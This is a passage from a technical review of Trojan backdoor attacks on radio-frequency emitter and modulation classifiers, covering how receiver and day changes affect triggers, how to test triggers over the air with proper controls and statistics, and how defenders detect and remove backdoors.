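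Their 20 radios were an unusually hard case, partly because the antenna testbed locked them to shared clocks, which would have removed most of the frequency offsets that help tell ordinary devices apart. On a more varied set of 50 Wi-Fi devices, supplied by the US defence research agency DARPA, networks given equalised samples identified 17% to 23% of signals from another day. Networks given raw samples identified about 2%, the rate expected from guessing.

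Hanna and colleagues tested a change of receiver more directly, using equalised packets that ten transmitters had sent on a single day. A network trained on one receiver's recordings was 99% accurate on that receiver and less than 33% accurate on five others. Training on more receivers helped, but the gain levelled off at about 20 receivers. The receivers stood in different places, so channel differences may still have caused some of the loss in accuracy.

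In a separate test of how accuracy changes between days, same-day scores exceeded 99%. But the training and test packets came from the same half-second recording, so those scores are a poor guide to performance even an hour later.

The problem remains in the newest results. *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) compares networks across 20 software-radio receivers. Networks that read raw I/Q samples did slightly better than spectrum-based ones at some receivers and much worse at others, including three receivers of the same model.

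Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustAgent-RFF*, trained six types of network on each of five datasets and tested them under new conditions. Accuracy fell by an average of 38.7 percentage points. The drop was largest on ORACLE, at about 75 points, although the change in conditions was modest. The networks were trained at four distances and tested at four others in between. On the LoRa dataset NetSTAR, where only the day changed, the average drop was about 5 points. The WiSig test changed the day but used the same nine receivers throughout, so it doesn't measure the effect of an unfamiliar receiver.

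The table gives accuracy in percent. Ranges cover the six networks that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Study | What changed | Devices | Guessing | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Al-Shawabka and colleagues, shared antenna | Day | 20 | 5 | 83.5 | 8.7 |
| Al-Shawabka and colleagues, cable | Day | 20 | 5 | 87.4 | 29.7 |
| Hanna and colleagues, WiSig | Receiver | 10 | 10 | 99 | Under 33 |
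| He and colleagues, simulated, raw I/Q | Receiver | 12 | 8.3 | 95.2 | 55.4 and 42.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, ORACLE | Distance | 12 | 8.3 | 83.9–92.7 | 9.2–25.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, WiSig | Day | 120 | 0.8 | 88.3–91.1 | 33.2–50.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, NetSTAR | Day | 20 | 5 | 42.3–65.1 | 38.3–52.7 |

A change of frequency can do similar damage. *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?* (Han, 2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which a model trained on one frequency channel had near-chance accuracy on a distant one. Accuracy recovered only when the training data covered several channels.

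### Whether a trigger outlasts the fingerprint

A Trojan planted using recordings from one receiver might fail, along with the emitter fingerprint, when the owner runs the classifier on another receiver. New hardware shifts the features the network computes for every record, with or without a trigger. If triggered signals land outside the region the network assigned to the target class, they will get some other label. This seems most likely when the trigger comes from the target's own recordings, as in Zhao and colleagues' explanation-guided attack, because those recordings also contain the old receiver's fingerprint.

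But the trigger could also keep working when the fingerprint no longer does, because it is a coarser feature, the same for every transmitter and usually stronger than the differences between them. In simulations by He and colleagues, one receiver changed the test signal by 1.6% of its energy. Suppose an attacker sent that receiver a noise burst 22 dB below the signal, like those in the encoder attack. If the receiver treated the burst like the rest of the signal, it would change the burst by about 1.6% too, and the match ρ with the learned pattern would stay around 0.99.

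The receiver disturbs the fingerprint much more than it disturbs the trigger. Its change to the whole signal is 7 to 22 dB stronger than the transmitter distortions that Yao and colleagues describe. That change is also about 4 dB stronger than the trigger burst, so although the trigger would keep its shape almost perfectly, the rest of the record would change by more than the trigger's own energy. This calculation can't show which label the network would give.

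Some indirect evidence suggests that networks learn features coarser than the marks of a single unit. Han divided 134 WiSig transmitters into their four hardware generations and compared this grouping with 999 random groupings of the same sizes. Han tested the networks only on transmitters they hadn't trained on, so they couldn't succeed by memorising devices. They did better with the real generations than with any random grouping, and a test on 15 LoRa devices of three models gave the same result.

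The effect was weak, though. Even with the real generations, Han could not establish that the networks extracted a positive amount of information. Devices of one generation may also have shared a location or a recording period. Han's test didn't change the receiver, so it can't show that coarse features survive such a change.

Researchers could separate the two possibilities by planting a Trojan with recordings from some receivers and triggering it on recordings from others. WiSig has recordings from 41 receivers, so it would allow this test. Zhao and colleagues used WiSig in their explanation-guided attack, but they don't report a split by receiver. Their trigger was also digital, so it was the same for every receiver.

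The attack on pre-trained encoders comes closer to a test across domains. Zhao and colleagues planted the Trojan using signals from different devices and recording conditions than the developer later used, and the triggers still caused errors in the developer's classifiers. In a preliminary test, raw signals from two datasets formed clearly separate groups, but the encoder mapped both into much the same region of its feature space. The researchers suggest that a response planted with one dataset could therefore affect signals from the other.

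This shows that a Trojan can survive a change of data between poisoning and use, but not what happens when a finished classifier is used with a new receiver. The developer trained the last part of each classifier on signals from the new setting, so the classifier could learn the fingerprints there. The triggers were again digital, and the study did not report results separately for each receiver.

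An owner whose classifier loses half its accuracy will probably recalibrate or retrain it. Calibration that makes the new receiver's samples resemble the old one's would tend to restore a transmitted trigger as well. Retraining on recordings pooled from many receivers should help with domain shift, but it also gives more people a chance to supply poisoned data.

### Six radios and no poisoning

The six-radio experiment in *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* shows how closely an ordinary failure can resemble a Trojan. All six radios were the same model and operated indoors at 5.78 GHz, with no line of sight between transmitters and receivers. The attacker's radio stood about 2 metres from the access point and recorded the four legitimate transmitters at the same time.

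In the main experiment, the transmitters sent Wi-Fi frames with random contents. The researchers trained a convolutional network on the access point's recordings, then made new ones two hours later with the transmitters in a different place. Training accuracy was 99.95%. On the new recordings, with no poisoning or trigger, the network misidentified device 4 as device 3 in 98.71% of cases.

The researchers measured only low correlations, well below 0.5, between the channels in the training and test conditions, which is evidence against device 4's new channel having resembled device 3's old one. They attribute the error to the network's failure to generalise. This is plausible, but low correlation doesn't show which feature caused the confusion. Another weakness is that the researchers normalised each device's samples separately, which a real access point couldn't do before it knew which device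 was transmitting.

The study reports a 95.96% success rate for replay, but it measured this on recordings made at the attacker's radio and describes no retransmission to the access point. The signals had passed through the attacker's receiver but not through its transmitter or over a second path through the air.

The 95.96% is therefore better evidence about a change of receiver and position than about replay. A real replay would add the flaws of the attacker's transmitter and another channel, which could raise or lower the success rate. The meaning of "success" is also unclear. The network had four outputs, one for each legitimate device, and no output for "unknown". It would have classified any input, even pure noise, as one of the authorised devices, so if success means being accepted as any authorised device, the rate would be 100%.

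In another test, the attacker's radio transmitted its own frames in the format of the legitimate ones, without copying any device's fingerprint. When the frames repeated the fixed contents used in training, the network labelled 98.06% of them as device 4. When the contents were random, it labelled 48.03% as device 3 and 37.68% as device 4. This suggests that the network had partly learned the repeated waveform instead of the radio that sent it.

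A confidence threshold didn't solve the problem. The researchers told the network to reject any signal for which its top score was below 0.95. It rejected 21.19% of one kind of attacker frame and 5.13% of the other, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which rate belongs to which kind. Either way, at least 78% of each kind got through. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness on public datasets. Among predictions made with at least 0.9 confidence under new conditions, 45.4% were wrong on WiSig and 83.9% on ORACLE.

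The researchers also reported that training on repeated frames made the network robust to changes of time and place. However, their list of datasets gives the same location for the training and test recordings, which casts doubt on the claim about place.

A stable wrong label, even one given with high confidence, is therefore not proof of a Trojan. As in the frequency example above, a new receiver or position can shift every signal from one device in much the same way, so that the signals consistently fall within another device's region. To attribute the label to a trigger, an auditor has to compare signals with and without the trigger at the same receiver, place and time.

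Domain shift can also hide a real Trojan. Suppose the six-radio classifier had a Trojan that targeted device 3. After the move, the classifier would already label device 4 as device 3 in 98.71% of cases, so the trigger could raise that rate by at most 1.29 percentage points. An auditor who tested only device 4 in the new location would see almost no effect and might wrongly clear the model.

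## Testing a trigger over the air

An authorised evaluator with a laboratory or a shielded range can test whether a claimed trigger works over the air. The test needs the Trojaned model, a clean model trained the same way, and the trigger, all of which stay fixed throughout.

The closest published example is a test of device imitation, not of a Trojan. In *Replicating the Signature*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) built signals that copied the hardware flaws of particular Bluetooth devices. They fed these signals directly into an emitter classifier, then transmitted them from a separate radio and compared the results.

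### Stating the claim before transmitting

The evaluator first writes down which radio sends the trigger and whose signal it should affect. Flowers and colleagues sort attacks this way into "direct access", "self protect" and "cover", which correspond to digital, transmitted and superposed triggers. They left "cover" attacks for later work.

The equipment for a test depends on how the trigger reaches the classifier. A transmitted trigger needs one radio, which sends the signal and trigger together. A superposed trigger needs two transmitters with separate oscillators, because a shared clock would remove much of the mismatch that the attacker has to overcome. A radio test can't validate a digital trigger, so the evaluator instead needs evidence that an attacker could get into the receiver, for instance with the malware that Tang and colleagues assume.

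The evaluator next chooses the target class and the success criterion. The criterion might be that the model labels at least 90% of triggered signals from other emitters as device 3, at every distance up to 50 metres. The evaluator has to fix the target before the test because a classifier in a new place may already give most of one device's signals the same wrong label, even without a trigger. An evaluator who chose the target afterwards could pick that label and report a high success rate for a trigger that had no effect.

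The evaluator also needs a rule for counting signals that the receiver misses. Suppose the evaluator sends 200 triggered packets, the receiver detects 120 and the model gives 114 of those the target label. The attack succeeds on 95% of the packets detected but only 57% of the packets sent, and a report should give both figures.

The evaluator should also check whether the receiver can still decode the message. In one of Albousayri and Hamdaoui's comparisons, a standard adversarial disturbance fooled the classifier about 63% of the time but also corrupted 14.63% of the bits. An emitter's owner would rarely accept that many errors, and their sudden rise could alert the receiver's operator.

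### Sending it through real hardware

The evaluator transmits inside a shielded room, through cables, or on frequencies cleared for the test. The evaluator also feeds the same signals into the model digitally as a baseline, and compares the two results to measure how much transmission weakens the trigger.

Hardware affects the result even at short range. Albousayri and Hamdaoui let each device warm up for six minutes before recording it. Their attacking radio added a frequency offset of about 870 Hz, and the attack's success rate varied by up to 20% depending on whether they corrected for that radio's distortions. A test report should therefore state what corrections the attacker could make. The evaluator should also send triggered and untriggered transmissions in random order, so that a drifting oscillator or a person crossing the room affects both alike.

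Albousayri and Hamdaoui transmitted under four conditions:

| Link between attacker and victim receiver | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---:|
| Cable | About 38 dB |
| 1.5 metres, clear path | About 26 dB |
| 1.5 metres, path blocked by a large metal reflector | 13.5–16 dB |
| 7 metres, with many reflections | 9–13 dB |

Success fell as the signal-to-noise ratio fell. But the echoes changed with it, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. An evaluator can separate the two effects with an adjustable attenuator, which weakens the signal without changing its paths. After moving an antenna, the evaluator can use the attenuator to restore the earlier signal-to-noise ratio, and any remaining change in success comes mainly from the new paths. For a superposed trigger, the evaluator has to vary the victim's and attacker's distances separately, because together they set the trigger's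 relative strength.

The receiver and the day also matter. Albousayri and Hamdaoui used two receivers of the same model, one for the victim and one for the attacker. The victim's receiver both supplied the classifier's training data and received the attack, so they didn't test a victim's receiver that had supplied no training data. A fuller test would include several such receivers and repeat the measurements on other days after restarting the equipment.

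The report should give the average success rate and the rate in the worst condition. An average of 80% could mean 80% at all five positions, or 100% at four and 0% at the fifth. The best condition also matters to a defender, since an attacker may be able to choose when and where to transmit.

A low success rate in one condition may be due to chance. Suppose a trigger works 90% of the time in every condition, and the evaluator runs 20 independent trials in each of 20 conditions. The chance that at least one condition will show a success rate of 75% or less is about 59%. The evaluator should repeat the worst condition with new recordings before drawing conclusions from it.

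### Four controls

A high rate of target labels doesn't by itself show that a Trojan caused them. The table gives invented results for an emitter classifier whose target class is device 3. Each figure is the share of signals from other devices that the model labelled as device 3. The receiver and position are the same throughout.

| Signal sent | Trojaned model | Clean model |
|---|---:|---:|
| No trigger | 22% | 20% |
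| Trigger | 91% | 31% |
| Random disturbance of equal energy | 34% | 30% |

The trigger raises the rate by 69 percentage points in the Trojaned model and by 11 points in the clean one. The 58-point difference is a better estimate of the Trojan's effect than the headline figure of 91%.

Feeding the triggered signal to a clean model tests whether the trigger would fool any network, for example because it resembles the target's own signal. The clean model should have the same design as the poisoned one and be trained on the same recordings, without the poisoning. Because each training run gives a slightly different network, it is best to train several clean models.

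The rotation study by Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, the clipping study by Salmi and Bogucka, and the explanation-guided fingerprint study all left this control out. Zhao and colleagues ran it on their encoders but reported only the loss of accuracy, which doesn't show whether the errors favoured one label.

Testing the Trojaned model on untriggered signals checks whether it already favours the target label under the test conditions, perhaps because of noise or a new location. Published studies nearly always report clean accuracy, but that figure doesn't show which wrong labels the model gives. The evaluator needs the share of untriggered signals that receive the target label, measured under the same conditions as the triggered ones.

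Sending a random disturbance with the same energy as the trigger shows whether the model responds to the trigger's shape or to any disturbance of that strength. The disturbance should match the trigger's length, position and bandwidth, and its values should change with every transmission. When a second transmitter superposes the trigger on the signal, that transmitter should send the disturbance in place of the trigger, which also rules out an effect from having another radio on the air.

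Flowers and colleagues used a control of this kind for adversarial examples. A crafted disturbance 10 dB below the signal reduced a modulation classifier's accuracy to below random guessing, while Gaussian noise needed about 8 dB more power to have the same effect. The main Trojan studies don't appear to include an equivalent test. The explanation-guided study compared its trigger with Gaussian noise, but it trained a network to respond to that noise, which made the noise an alternative trigger rather than a control.

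A receiver not used in training can make a classifier assign ordinary signals to the target class. An evaluator who tests such a receiver with only triggered signals will mistake this effect for the trigger's. Testing the same receiver with untriggered signals separates the two effects, but none of the main radio Trojan experiments appears to report this control.

If the triggered signals come from an unfamiliar transmitter, that transmitter must also send them without the trigger, because a classifier may give its signals a consistent label even without a Trojan. The network in *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* had no Trojan, yet it gave nearly all of one set of frames from an unenrolled radio the same label.

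### Counting independent trials

Suppose a trigger succeeds in 190 of 200 trials. If the trials are independent, the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%.

But the evaluator may have placed the antenna in ten positions and cut 20 segments from the recording at each. Segments from one position share the same echoes, equipment temperature and relative strengths, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If *n* is the number of segments, *m* the number per position and *r* the correlation between outcomes at the same position, the effective sample size is roughly

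$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

The table applies this to a measured success rate of 95%, using the effective sample size in the Wilson formula.

| Correlation within a position, *r* | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 200 | 91–97% |
| 0.1 | 69 | 87–98% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 76–99% |
| 1 | 10 | 66–99% |

The last row is a limiting case, because if all segments at each position agreed, the overall success rate could only be a multiple of 10%. The third row is quite realistic, since *r* would be about 0.47 if all ten failures occurred at one position, where the trigger worked half the time. Cutting each recording into 2,000 segments instead of 20 would barely narrow the interval.

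The sample size for a claim about positions is the number of positions tested. If a trigger works at all ten positions chosen at random from the area of interest, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence only that it works in at least 74% of positions there. Raising that figure to 95% at the same confidence would take 59 successes without a failure. Receivers and days need their own counts, since testing 59 positions with one receiver on one afternoon doesn't measure how much the result varies between receivers or days.

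In their digital tests, Albousayri and Hamdaoui trained seven victim networks and seven attacker networks from different random starting points and tested all 49 pairings. This shows whether a result depends on a lucky training run. But the pairings for each dataset share the same recordings, so measuring how the result varies across rooms or radios would still require repeated transmissions.

### When training and test share a recording

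The same dependence between segments does more harm when a researcher shuffles them and splits each recording's segments between the training and test sets. The network can then score well by recognising the recording's background and echoes.

Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured this effect on DroneRF, a public dataset of drone radio signals. The task was to tell two drone models apart, with four independent recordings of each. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.74 with shuffled segments and 0.46 when Shulman held out whole recordings. Macro-F1 combines missed and false identifications for each class, and guessing between two equally common classes scores about 0.5.

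A classifier can easily memorise so few recordings. Shulman estimates that one with about 20 features could almost certainly separate the eight recordings by label, whatever the labels were. In a simulation where the best possible accuracy on new recordings was about 65%, accuracy in shuffled tests approached 100% as the background differences between recordings grew, while accuracy on held-out recordings fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

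Leakage can make a Trojan look more effective in the same way. Suppose someone records all the poisoned signals in one session and gives them the target label. The network may learn that session's echoes instead of the trigger. It might then give the target label to 98% of triggered segments from that session but only 30% from new sessions. The measured success rate would be 98% in a shuffled test, 64% in a test drawn equally from old and new sessions, and 30% only in a test that holds out whole sessions. Testing untriggered signals from the poisoned session would reveal the mistake, because the network would also give many of them the target label.

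The evaluator should therefore assign whole recordings to either training or testing before cutting them into segments. If several receivers record the same transmission, all the copies should go on the same side of the split. Shulman also recommends reporting the shuffled and held-out scores together, so that readers can see how much shuffling inflates the score. Some datasets cannot be split this way because the publisher released segments without identifying the recordings they came from.

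Shulman gives a confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.47 for the held-out score, calculated by repeatedly resampling individual predictions. This method treats segments from the same recording as independent, even when whole recordings are held out. With only eight recordings, the real uncertainty is probably much larger, as Shulman's own argument about independent recordings implies.

### Simulators, cables, emulators and testbeds

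Researchers often test radio classifiers without sending signals through open air, even in some papers that call an attack "over the air" or "physical". Simulation lets them repeat a test exactly and change one setting at a time, but it includes only the hardware flaws and channel effects that someone programmed into it.

A cable test uses real transmitters and receivers. With two transmitters and a combiner, it can also include the mismatch between their oscillators. A cable test leaves out antennas, reflections and interference, so success over a cable shows that a trigger can pass through the hardware but not that it would work across a room.

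A channel emulator, connected between the radios, digitises the incoming signal, adds programmed delays, echoes and fading, and sends the result to the receiver. The evaluator can repeat the same channel with and without the trigger, which is nearly impossible outdoors. For a superposed trigger, each transmitter needs its own emulated channel. The emulator can reproduce only the paths programmed into it, and its converters and oscillators may distort the signal. These distortions matter little for recognising QPSK but could disturb an emitter's fingerprint, so signals without the trigger must also pass through the emulator.

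Shared testbeds make it easier to test many transmitters and receivers because they have more radios than most laboratories own. The CORES signals, for example, came from Wi-Fi cards arranged in a grid at the Orbit testbed. But the radios stay in fixed positions, so a classifier can learn each device's location, and one building can't reproduce the conditions along a coastline or in a moving vehicle. Some testbeds also lock their radios to a common clock, and the evaluator has to turn off this synchronization before testing a superposed trigger.

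These methods work best together. An evaluator can use an emulator to test a trigger under hundreds of channel conditions, then repeat on a range the tests where it did best and worst, using the antennas and receivers that the working system will have.

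## Screening a classifier for Trojans and removing them

Unlike an evaluator testing a claimed trigger over the air, a defender usually doesn't have the trigger and has to look for signs of a Trojan in the training data, the model or its outputs. Researchers designed most of these detection methods for image classifiers. The results for radio classifiers come largely from people who were proposing an attack and had an interest in it going undetected, so their reports of failed detection are weaker evidence than a neutral test.

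### When the training data are available

A poison-label attack adds records to the target class, so counting the labels would sometimes reveal it. In their explanation-guided attack on emitter classifiers, Zhao and colleagues altered 10% of the training records and labelled them all as the first device. WiSig has 130 devices, so each should supply about 0.8% of the records. If the altered records came evenly from all devices, the first device would have had about 14 times its normal share. In ORACLE, which has 16 devices, it would have had about 2.5 times its share. Zhao and colleagues don't report trying this check. An attacker can make it less useful by altering fewer records. A poisoning rate of 1.4%, which was enough for Tang and colleagues' attack, would enlarge one of 16 equal classes by only about a fifth.

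In a modulation dataset, the defender can also check whether a signal's statistics agree with its label. One useful statistic is

$$\kappa = \frac{E|y|^4}{\left(E|y|^2\right)^2}$$

where *y* is a received symbol and *E* is the average over symbols. For ideal 8PSK, whose points all have the same amplitude, κ is 1. For ideal 16-QAM it is 1.32. Rotation changes no amplitudes, so a rotated 16-QAM record falsely labelled 8PSK still has a κ of about 1.32. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, Huang, Liu and Wang call statistics of this kind particularly effective against the rotation attack. Their own poisoned records would pass the check, because those are genuine BPSK signals with a tiny change and a correct label.

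Noise, fading and filtering all shift κ, and a RadioML record holds only 8 to 16 symbols, so a single record gives only a rough estimate of κ. The check also doesn't work for emitter labels, because an individual radio's fingerprint has no textbook value to compare against.

**Outlier statistics.** A more general approach is to look for records that the network processes in an unusual way. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu took the outputs of the last hidden layer, called activations, and measured how far each value *X* lay from the median:

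$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|X - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median of all those distances. An index above 2 counts as an outlier. The method assumes that poisoned records are few and lie far from the rest. With 480 altered records per label, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu saw a clear difference between poisoned and clean records. Defenders most need the method when fewer records are poisoned, but with 48 per label the difference wasn't statistically significant.

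Zhao and colleagues tried another outlier detector, the isolation forest. It splits the data at random values until each record is isolated, and flags the records that need the fewest splits. With its default settings, it flagged 16% of clean ORACLE records and 16.9% of those with the explanation-guided trigger, so it hardly distinguished between them. It flagged 44% of the clean LoRa records, which would make it useless for cleaning that dataset. Cruder triggers were easier to find. On ORACLE, it flagged 35% of the records with a Gaussian-noise trigger. It also did poorly against the encoder attack by Zhao and colleagues, whose noise bursts changed the share of flagged records by between −4.7 and +6.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

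In **activation clustering**, the defender trains a network on the suspect data, passes every training record through it and saves the last hidden layer's activations. For each label, the defender reduces the activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with *k*-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. The method assumes that poisoned records and genuine members of the target class produce different activations, even though the network gives them the same label, and so form separate groups.

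Three radio studies seem to disagree about whether this works, but they ran different tests.

In 2019, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu poisoned 80 records and compressed the activations with t-SNE, a method for drawing many-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. They then used a support vector machine to separate clean from poisoned records with over 98% accuracy. They tried a range of t-SNE settings and tuned the support vector machine. But this method needs training examples labeled clean or poisoned, and a defender who had those labels could just delete the poisoned records. The accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the records was poisoned. If it was one in ten, calling every record clean would score 90%. The result shows that the activations differ between clean and poisoned records, but not that a defender could find the difference without labels.

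Huang, Liu and Wang clustered the records with *k*-means, without a list of which were poisoned, as a defender could. At 18 dB, the 8PSK records formed one group, while those labelled BPSK formed two. Detection became more reliable as the attacker's patch got longer, and noise made little difference. The conditions favoured the defender, however, because 40% of the BPSK class was poisoned.

*K*-means with two centres always returns two groups, even from clean data, so the defender needs a measure of how separate they are. A common one is the silhouette score,

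$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is a record's average distance from the others in its own group and *b* its average distance from those in the other group. The average score is near 1 for two compact, distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Salmi and Bogucka expected a score above 0.4 if clustering could detect their clipping trigger, and they measured about 0.07.

Their test used clean and triggered test signals, not training data. The clean signals came from several modulations, so the strongest divisions among the activations may have been unrelated to the trigger. Screening the training data would mean checking whether the records labelled with one modulation fall into two groups, and the score of 0.07 doesn't show whether they do. The activations of clean and triggered signals must have differed, because the network's final layer works from them and gave the target label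 to over 90% of triggered signals.

Even a clear split doesn't prove poisoning. Recordings of one emitter may form two groups simply because they come from different days or receivers. The defender should compare the groups with the recording log before deleting anything. The defender also shouldn't assume that the smaller group is the poisoned one. In the WiSig example above, poisoned records would have made up over 90% of the first device's class.

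A newer general method may be worth trying on radio data. In *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan et al. (2025) train a model on the untrusted data and compare how widely the directions of its activation gradients spread within each class. An unusual spread identifies the target class, and the method then filters out the poisoned records in that class.

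### When only the model is available

Clustering the training data won't help a customer whose contractor added the trigger during training, because the customer's files never contained it.

Neural Cleanse works backwards from the model's answers. For each label *k*, the defender searches for a small change that would make the model assign that label to signals of every other class. The search minimises

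$$\sum_x L\big(F((1-m)\odot x + m\odot t),\,k\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Here *F* is the model, *L* is the penalty for any answer other than *k*, and *t* is a pattern of replacement values. The mask *m* sets how much of each sample to replace, ⊙ means multiplication sample by sample, and λ sets how strongly to penalize a larger mask. The defender needs the model's gradients and some clean signals, and assumes that a Trojan creates a shortcut, so the target label will need a much smaller mask than the others.

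The defender uses the anomaly index to decide whether a mask is unusually small. Suppose a model has five labels with mask sizes 12, 40, 44, 46 and 49. The median size is 44. The distances from it are 32, 4, 0, 2 and 5, and their median, the MAD, is 4. The label with mask size 12 has an anomaly index of 32 / (1.4826 × 4), or about 5.4, so the defender suspects that label.

Tang and colleagues report that their jointly trained triggers stayed below the threshold of 2 in both modulation and emitter classifiers, with and without changed labels. One possible reason in the emitter case is that nominally identical radios differ very little. If a small change can move a signal from any device to any other, even in a clean model, the target label's small mask won't stand out.

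For the clipping Trojan, Salmi and Bogucka report indices between 0.92 and 1.13 for all eleven modulations. They explain that a fixed additive pattern can't reproduce clipping distortion because the distortion depends on the signal. That is plausible, but the reported values can't be standard indices. With eleven labels, the one with the median value must score exactly zero, as 44 does in the example, and about half the labels must score no more than 0.67. Salmi and Bogucka may have used another formula or reported something other than one index per label. Either way, the figures are poor evidence that Neural Cleanse failed.

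The threshold of 2 also suits small classifiers better than large ones. If the mask sizes of a clean model follow a normal distribution, each label has about a 2.3% chance of being flagged because its mask is unusually small. With 11 independent labels, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 22%, and with the 130 devices in the WiSig experiment it is about 95%. A defender with a large emitter classifier should therefore set the threshold by running Neural Cleanse on several clean models of the same design.

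A quicker check needs no signals. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) hypothesizes that a Trojan leaves a detectable mark in the weights of the final layer. It evaluates over 700 models, with five datasets and six types of trigger, and reports 100% detection on datasets commonly used in Trojan research. This check is unlikely to find a Trojan in a pre-trained encoder, because the developer trains the final layer afterwards on clean data. Neural Cleanse also has difficulty with such an encoder, which can contain several triggers that lead to different devices. Several masks would then be small, which would raise the spread against which the index measures each one.

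### When only incoming signals are available

STRIP (STRong Intentional Perturbation) tests one signal at a time while the classifier is in use. The operator mixes the incoming signal with many clean ones from a stored set and sends each mixture to the model. An ordinary signal should receive various labels as the mixtures change. A triggered signal should keep getting the target label, because the trigger is in every mixture. The operator measures the variety with the entropy

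$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where *p_k* is the model's probability for label *k*, and averages it over the mixtures. Low entropy raises an alarm. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the idea as turning the attacker's use of an input-agnostic trigger, one that works on any signal, into an advantage for the defender. STRIP should therefore do badly against triggers that depend on the signal carrying them.

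Another problem with radio is that a network that learned the trigger on single signals may not respond to it when two I/Q records are added together. The sum resembles a collision between two transmissions, and a trigger 22 dB below its own signal is also about 22 dB below the added one. By contrast, covering half an image with another often leaves a sticker visible.

The reported failures take at least two forms. In the test by Salmi and Bogucka, the average entropy was 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for triggered ones, so mixing produced varied answers for both. In the test by Tang and colleagues, entropy mostly lay between 0 and 0.4 for both Trojaned and clean models, so mixing seems to have changed the model's answer too rarely, even without a trigger. A different mixing strength might have improved either test, but a defender would have to choose it without knowing the trigger.

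Zhao and colleagues had mixed results with STRIP on emitter fingerprints. Most triggers raised entropy instead of lowering it; the explanation-guided trigger, for example, raised it by 0.30 on CORES spectrograms. STRIP doesn't flag increases, but an unusually high value could also be a warning sign. The paper gives only average differences, so it doesn't show how well a two-sided test would separate triggered signals from clean ones. STRIP did detect a crude trigger that overwrote the first eight samples of ORACLE records. In the encoder study, all the average differences were below 0.06.

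Salmi and Bogucka also ran the three detectors on the explanation-guided modulation trigger and on its two rivals.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse index (alarm above 2) | STRIP entropy gap | STRIP confidence | Activation clustering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Amplifier clipping | 0.92–1.13 | 0.02 | Below 54% | Silhouette 0.07 |
| Explanation-guided | 0.92–1.13 | 0.02 | 54% | 8.15% detected |
| Random-location noise | 1.1 | 0.05 | 60% | 29.3% detected |
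| Fixed I and Q pattern | 2.6 | 0.8 | 95% | 72.2% detected |

All three methods detected the fixed pattern, which fits their assumptions best because it is the same for every signal. The first two rows describe different triggers in different simulations, yet their Neural Cleanse ranges agree to two decimal places and their STRIP figures are nearly the same. Until someone repeats the tests, it is safer to count the two rows as one result.

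### Why most live alarms would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if triggered signals are rare. If a share *p* of signals carry the trigger, and the detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of ordinary signals, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a detector flags 95% of triggered signals and 5% of ordinary ones. If one of 10,000 received signals is triggered, the detector will raise about 500 false alarms and usually one real one, so about one alarm in 500 is real.

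The same detector would be far more useful on poisoned training data, where altered records are more common.

| Share with the trigger | Real alarms per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 20 | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.2% |

False alarms also do less harm there. A developer can discard 5% of the clean records with little loss, but an operator who has to investigate 500 false alarms for each real one will soon stop checking them. For half of the live alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

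The operator could wait for several alarms from the same emitter before acting. If errors were independent, five ordinary signals in a row would all raise alarms only about three times in ten million, while five triggered signals would all do so 77% of the time. But errors usually aren't independent. For example, an emitter behind a metal building may look strange to the detector in every packet it sends.

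### Changing the input

Some defenders may prefer to process every signal to destroy any trigger, without first checking whether there is one. The processing has to suit the trigger. A network trained on processed but still poisoned data can learn whatever remains of the trigger.

Spectrograms give limited protection, since the explanation-guided trigger still usually worked on the spectrogram networks Zhao and colleagues tested. But converting signals to spectrograms did make some triggers easier to detect. On CORES, the isolation forest flagged 6% of records with the Gaussian-noise trigger as I/Q data and 53% as spectrograms. For the explanation-guided trigger, the share rose from 2% to 9%.

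A trigger that rotates the signal's phase by a constant amount multiplies every value in the spectrogram by the same phase factor, so keeping only the magnitudes removes the trigger completely. This also discards phase information that the classifier may need.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried to defeat their own trigger with random rotation, but rejected this defence because it cut clean accuracy from 80% to 52% or 37%. They don't report how much less often the trigger worked. The trigger should fail when the rotation angles cover the full circle.

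The loss may be avoidable, since random phases did little harm in *RF Signal Classification with Synthetic Training Data and its Real-World Performance*. The 37% figure is also odd, because rotating the test signals in the same way as the training signals should make the two more alike and help the network. The loss may therefore have come from the way Davaslioglu and Sagduyu trained it. A defender could reasonably try random rotation again with a larger network or more training data. Rotation wouldn't remove a patch, which keeps its shape when it rotates with the rest of the signal.

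### Removing a Trojan from a trained model

Pruning removes neurons that clean signals barely activate, on the assumption that the Trojan uses neurons the ordinary task doesn't need. Fine-tuning continues training on clean, correctly labelled data, in the hope that the network will stop responding to the trigger. Fine-pruning prunes the network and then fine-tunes it.

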